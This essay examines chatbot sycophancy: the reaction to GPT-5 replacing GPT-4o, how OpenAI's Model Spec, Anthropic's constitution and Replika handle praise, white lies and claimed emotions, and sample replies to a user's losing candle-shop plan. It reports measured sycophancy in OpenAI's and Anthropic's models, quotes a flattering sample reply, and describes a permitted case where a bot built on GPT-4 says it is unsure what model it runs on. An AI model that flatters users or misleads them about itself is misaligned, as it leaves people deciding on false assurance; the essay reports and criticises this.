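The company also promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That is a better measure than a click made seconds after a compliment, but flattery can keep people satisfied for a long time. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who talked to a sycophantic chatbot felt more understood as the weeks passed.

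### The replacement that seemed cold

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and described it as less effusive than GPT-4o, which it removed from ChatGPT the same day. In the company's own tests, changes to training had cut sycophantic replies from 14.5% to under 6%.

Many users hated the change. They called GPT-5 curt and lifeless, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. About a week after the release, it announced that it was making GPT-5 warmer with small touches such as "Good question", and said that its tests showed no increase in sycophancy. Such phrases are much like the compliments in Sun and Wang's experiment, where praise made an agent seem less sincere only when the agent also adjusted its opinions to suit the user. OpenAI's compromise was therefore reasonable if the warmer GPT-5 did not adjust its opinions in this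 way.

The protest doesn't show how much warmth most people wanted. People who were content with GPT-5 had no reason to post about it, and those who complained had lost a familiar model overnight, which might have upset them even if the new one had been just as friendly. Some would probably have got used to GPT-5, as Kirk and colleagues' participants got used to a cold model over a month. But the protest does show that a company can't treat a chatbot's manner as a minor detail. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an interview that month that some users had asked for the flattering version back because nobody in their lives had ever supported them.

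Altman concluded that people needed more control over the model's personality. GPT-5 had launched with four optional personalities called Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. In November 2025, OpenAI renamed Listener as Friendly and added Professional, Candid and Quirky, and in December it introduced separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

In February 2026, OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure probably understates the demand, since people who didn't pay had been unable to choose it for six months. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users can be several hundred thousand people. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports that some users find ChatGPT as sycophantic as ever despite the change of models, although the writer's own five tests suggested otherwise.

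### What the companies tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are long public documents that describe how each company's models should behave. The company behind Replika, a companion app, has made its approach known mostly through advertising and its founder's talks.

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* introduced an early version of the document and described the default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". In October 2026, the company reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed guidance on style so that the model can adapt to each person's preferences.

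That adaptation has a limit. Users can ask the model to argue from a particular point of view, but Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the model should not infer that preference from what they seem to want to hear. So ChatGPT may conclude from earlier chats that someone likes a gentle tone, but not that they want to be told their plan is good.

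In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar to the old in philosophy and in practice. He regrets that OpenAI treated its references to kindness and its section on loving humanity as matters of style and removed them. He also quotes a new passage, which warns that a model fails its users if it "optimizes for immediate approval" but is paternalistic if it privately decides what they "really" want. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the sender might regret. The model can mention that risk but should leave the decision to the sender.

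The table compares OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the edition of October 2025, with Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| White lies | Forbidden by default, but an explicit instruction can override this | Forbidden in anything Claude sincerely asserts |
| Praise | The model should be "a firm sounding board", not "a sponge that doles out praise" | No flattery and no "empty validation" |
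| Claimed feelings | "I'm really sorry" is acceptable, but "talking to you makes me so happy" is not | Claude may express any emotions it has, where the setting suits |
| Encouragement to return | No relationship that undermines human ties, and no unprompted escalation of closeness | No optimising for engagement or reliance |

Anthropic and OpenAI are closest on praise, and they start from almost the same rule on white lies. *Listing the virtues from Claude's "Constitution"* quotes Anthropic's rule that Claude "should not even tell white lies". In OpenAI's example, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him. The model should not say it is sure she will, but it can say it can't predict her answer and offer to talk about rebuilding trust.

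OpenAI and Anthropic differ over exceptions, mostly over what a business may instruct the model to do. In another of OpenAI's examples, a company has built a bot called Fred on GPT-4 and wants to hide this. If a user asks which model it runs on, Fred may reply that it isn't sure. Anthropic lets Claude decline to say which model a product uses, but not deny being Claude. The difference is smaller for individual users, because Anthropic doesn't count it as lying when Claude plays a role the user has set up. Anthropic sets such a strict standard partly because it sees Claude's position and influence in society as unlike any individual's, a reason Mowshowitz discusses in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*.

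Anthropic gives Claude a lot of freedom to choose what to emphasise. If someone asks whether they could have saved a pet that died of a preventable illness, Claude shouldn't claim that nothing could have been done. It can point out that things look clearer in hindsight and that the person's grief reflects how much they cared. *Claude's constitution is an excellent guide for humans too* quotes Anthropic's phrase for this, "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic". The approach seems sensible, but outsiders would find it hard to check, because tactful emphasis and misleading omission can look the same.

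The companies differ most on how a chatbot should talk about its own feelings. In its examples, OpenAI rejects emotional language when it draws the user closer, but accepts "I'm really sorry". That phrase expresses much the same feeling as the phrases that made Seitz's chatbots seem less authentic. Anthropic treats it as an open question whether Claude has anything like emotions, and doesn't want Claude to hide them if it does. A user who is certain that software feels nothing may find Claude's statements about its emotions fake, even if Anthropic considers them honest.

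Replika has promoted itself as a companion "who cares" and is "always on your side". The first phrase is an outright claim that the companion has feelings. The second could mean only loyalty, but a user could easily take it as a promise to agree. Replika also lets people choose a romantic relationship with their companion, whereas OpenAI's 2025 rules forbid the model to start flirting. The two companies' stated aims are closer on encouraging users to return. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded Replika, argued in a 2024 TED talk that companies should design AI companions to help people flourish and not to keep them engaged, although a subscription business has an obvious reason to keep them engaged.

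These statements don't guarantee how a model will behave. *SpecEval* (2025) notes that the flattering GPT-4o update broke OpenAI's own rules, and OpenAI says its models still don't fully reflect the Spec. When Anthropic examined conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, it found sycophancy in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to figures Willison quotes. People may badly want agreement on these subjects, and a model has few facts to rely on.

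### Five answers to a weak business plan

Suppose the woman gives up on interviews and decides to open a candle shop with her savings of $30,000. She makes $7 on each candle, and rent and other fixed costs would come to $3,500 a month. To break even, before paying herself anything, she would have to sell:

3,500 / 7 = 500 candles a month

She sells about 40 a month at a market. At that rate the shop would lose $3,220 a month and use up her savings in just over nine months. She tells a chatbot that she is about to sign the lease and asks what it thinks. A flattering reply would be, "I'm so excited for you! Your passion will make this shop a huge success."

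#### Offering help instead of claiming a feeling

"I can help you test this before you sign. You'd need to sell about 500 candles a month to cover your costs, and you sell 40 now. Shall we work out what would have to change?"

This reply makes no claim about the chatbot's feelings, so she has less to disbelieve. Offers of help made Seitz's chatbot seem nearly as warm as expressions of empathy did, with less harm to its perceived authenticity. But the reply doesn't mention the months of rejection that led her to the idea. Someone who wants her disappointment acknowledged first may find it brisk.

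#### A warm manner with a steady stance

"After the months you've had, it makes sense to want something of your own. I don't think the shop can work as planned, though. It needs 500 sales a month and you have 40, so your savings would be gone in about nine months."

The chatbot is kind about her reasons but firm about the plan, and it has to stay firm when she replies that her friends love the candles. It might agree that this is encouraging and point out that she still needs another 460 sales. This approach gives up the easy pleasure of agreement, and some users will go elsewhere to find it. It is also hard to build, since most of the sycophancy that Pulipaka and colleagues recorded came after a chatbot's first reply.

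#### Asking whether she wants comfort or critique

"Would you like to go through the numbers now, or talk first about why you want to do this? Either way, I'd hold off on signing the lease until we've looked at the sales you'd need."

People often ask each other this question, and it avoids guessing at her mood. But it adds a turn to the conversation, which becomes tiresome if the chatbot asks every time. She may also choose comfort whenever she most needs criticism, so the reply includes a warning whatever she answers. Otherwise, the chatbot could treat her choice as permission to withhold a fact that would change her decision.

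#### Letting her set the tone

If a user who is thinking of opening a shop has chosen a friendly setting, the chatbot might write, "I can see why a shop appeals to you! Before you sign, though, let's look at the sales. You'd need 500 a month, and you're at 40." With a blunt setting, it might write, "Don't sign. You need 500 sales a month and you have 40. You'd be broke in nine months."

Both replies contain the same facts, so the setting changes only the manner. In practice, it is hard to change the manner without affecting the content. The Oxford researchers found that just instructing models to be warm led some of them to make more mistakes, so a company would need to test the accuracy of every setting it offers. The company also gives up some control over whether the tone suits the occasion, since a user who chose bluntness when she felt confident may find it too much on a bad night.

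#### Judging success by what happens later

Measuring long-term outcomes changes which replies a company rewards, and only indirectly changes how they read. If a user asks about opening a shop, training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would probably favour a flattering reply. If the company looked at her savings a year later, it might favour something like, "Try a weekend stall for three months before you take on a lease. Keep a record of your sales, and show the figures to someone who runs a shop."

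Judging a model's advice by what later happens to users is difficult because outcomes take a long time to appear and have many causes. Suppose that 10% of users with risky plans lose their savings, and that better advice would reduce this to 8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a company would have to follow about 3,200 people in each of two groups for perhaps a year, and learn a good deal about their finances. By then, it would have replaced the model. It would also have to decide what counts as success, since a user who spent her savings on a shop that closed after nine months might still prefer that to never having tried.

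A company could combine several of these approaches. For example, the friendly reply is also steady, and the company can check over a longer period whether people who received it made better decisions.

### Should users choose?

One reason to let users choose a chatbot's tone is that their preferences differ. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that "a single default can't capture every preference". In the experiments on cheerful service bots, some customers enjoyed the cheerfulness while others just wanted their refund, so a single tone would have annoyed one group or the other.

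Another argument for letting users choose the tone is autonomy. An adult can choose a gentle doctor or a stern one, and it isn't obvious why a software company should make that choice for them. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI defended the model's neutrality on moral questions by saying its goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it". The same reasoning applies to tone, since a company that imposes candour on everyone for their own good is shaping its users.

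One objection to letting users choose is that many would choose flattery, as most of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants did when they could compare three chatbots. Users may also not realise what they have chosen. Someone who selects "Friendly" is probably asking for kindness, and would be dismayed to learn that the setting also made the chatbot less likely to mention the 500 candles. The choice can also affect people who had no say in it, such as the other person in a quarrel.

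This objection is strong against letting users adjust how truthful a chatbot is, but much weaker against letting them adjust its tone. A company can offer a wide range of tones while keeping facts and warnings the same. Anthropic does something similar by letting users ask Claude for harsh feedback, since harsher wording doesn't remove any information.

Some people will still want only encouragement, sometimes for good reason. A woman who has already signed the lease on a shop, for example, may want courage for opening day. OpenAI's rule that users must ask openly for a one-sided view works fairly well here, because she would know that the chatbot is encouraging her and not assessing her plan. That knowledge may not fully protect her, since players in Fogg and Nass's study enjoyed praise they knew was random. If she later asks whether to borrow money for a second shop, the chatbot should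 go back to giving its own assessment and tell her so.
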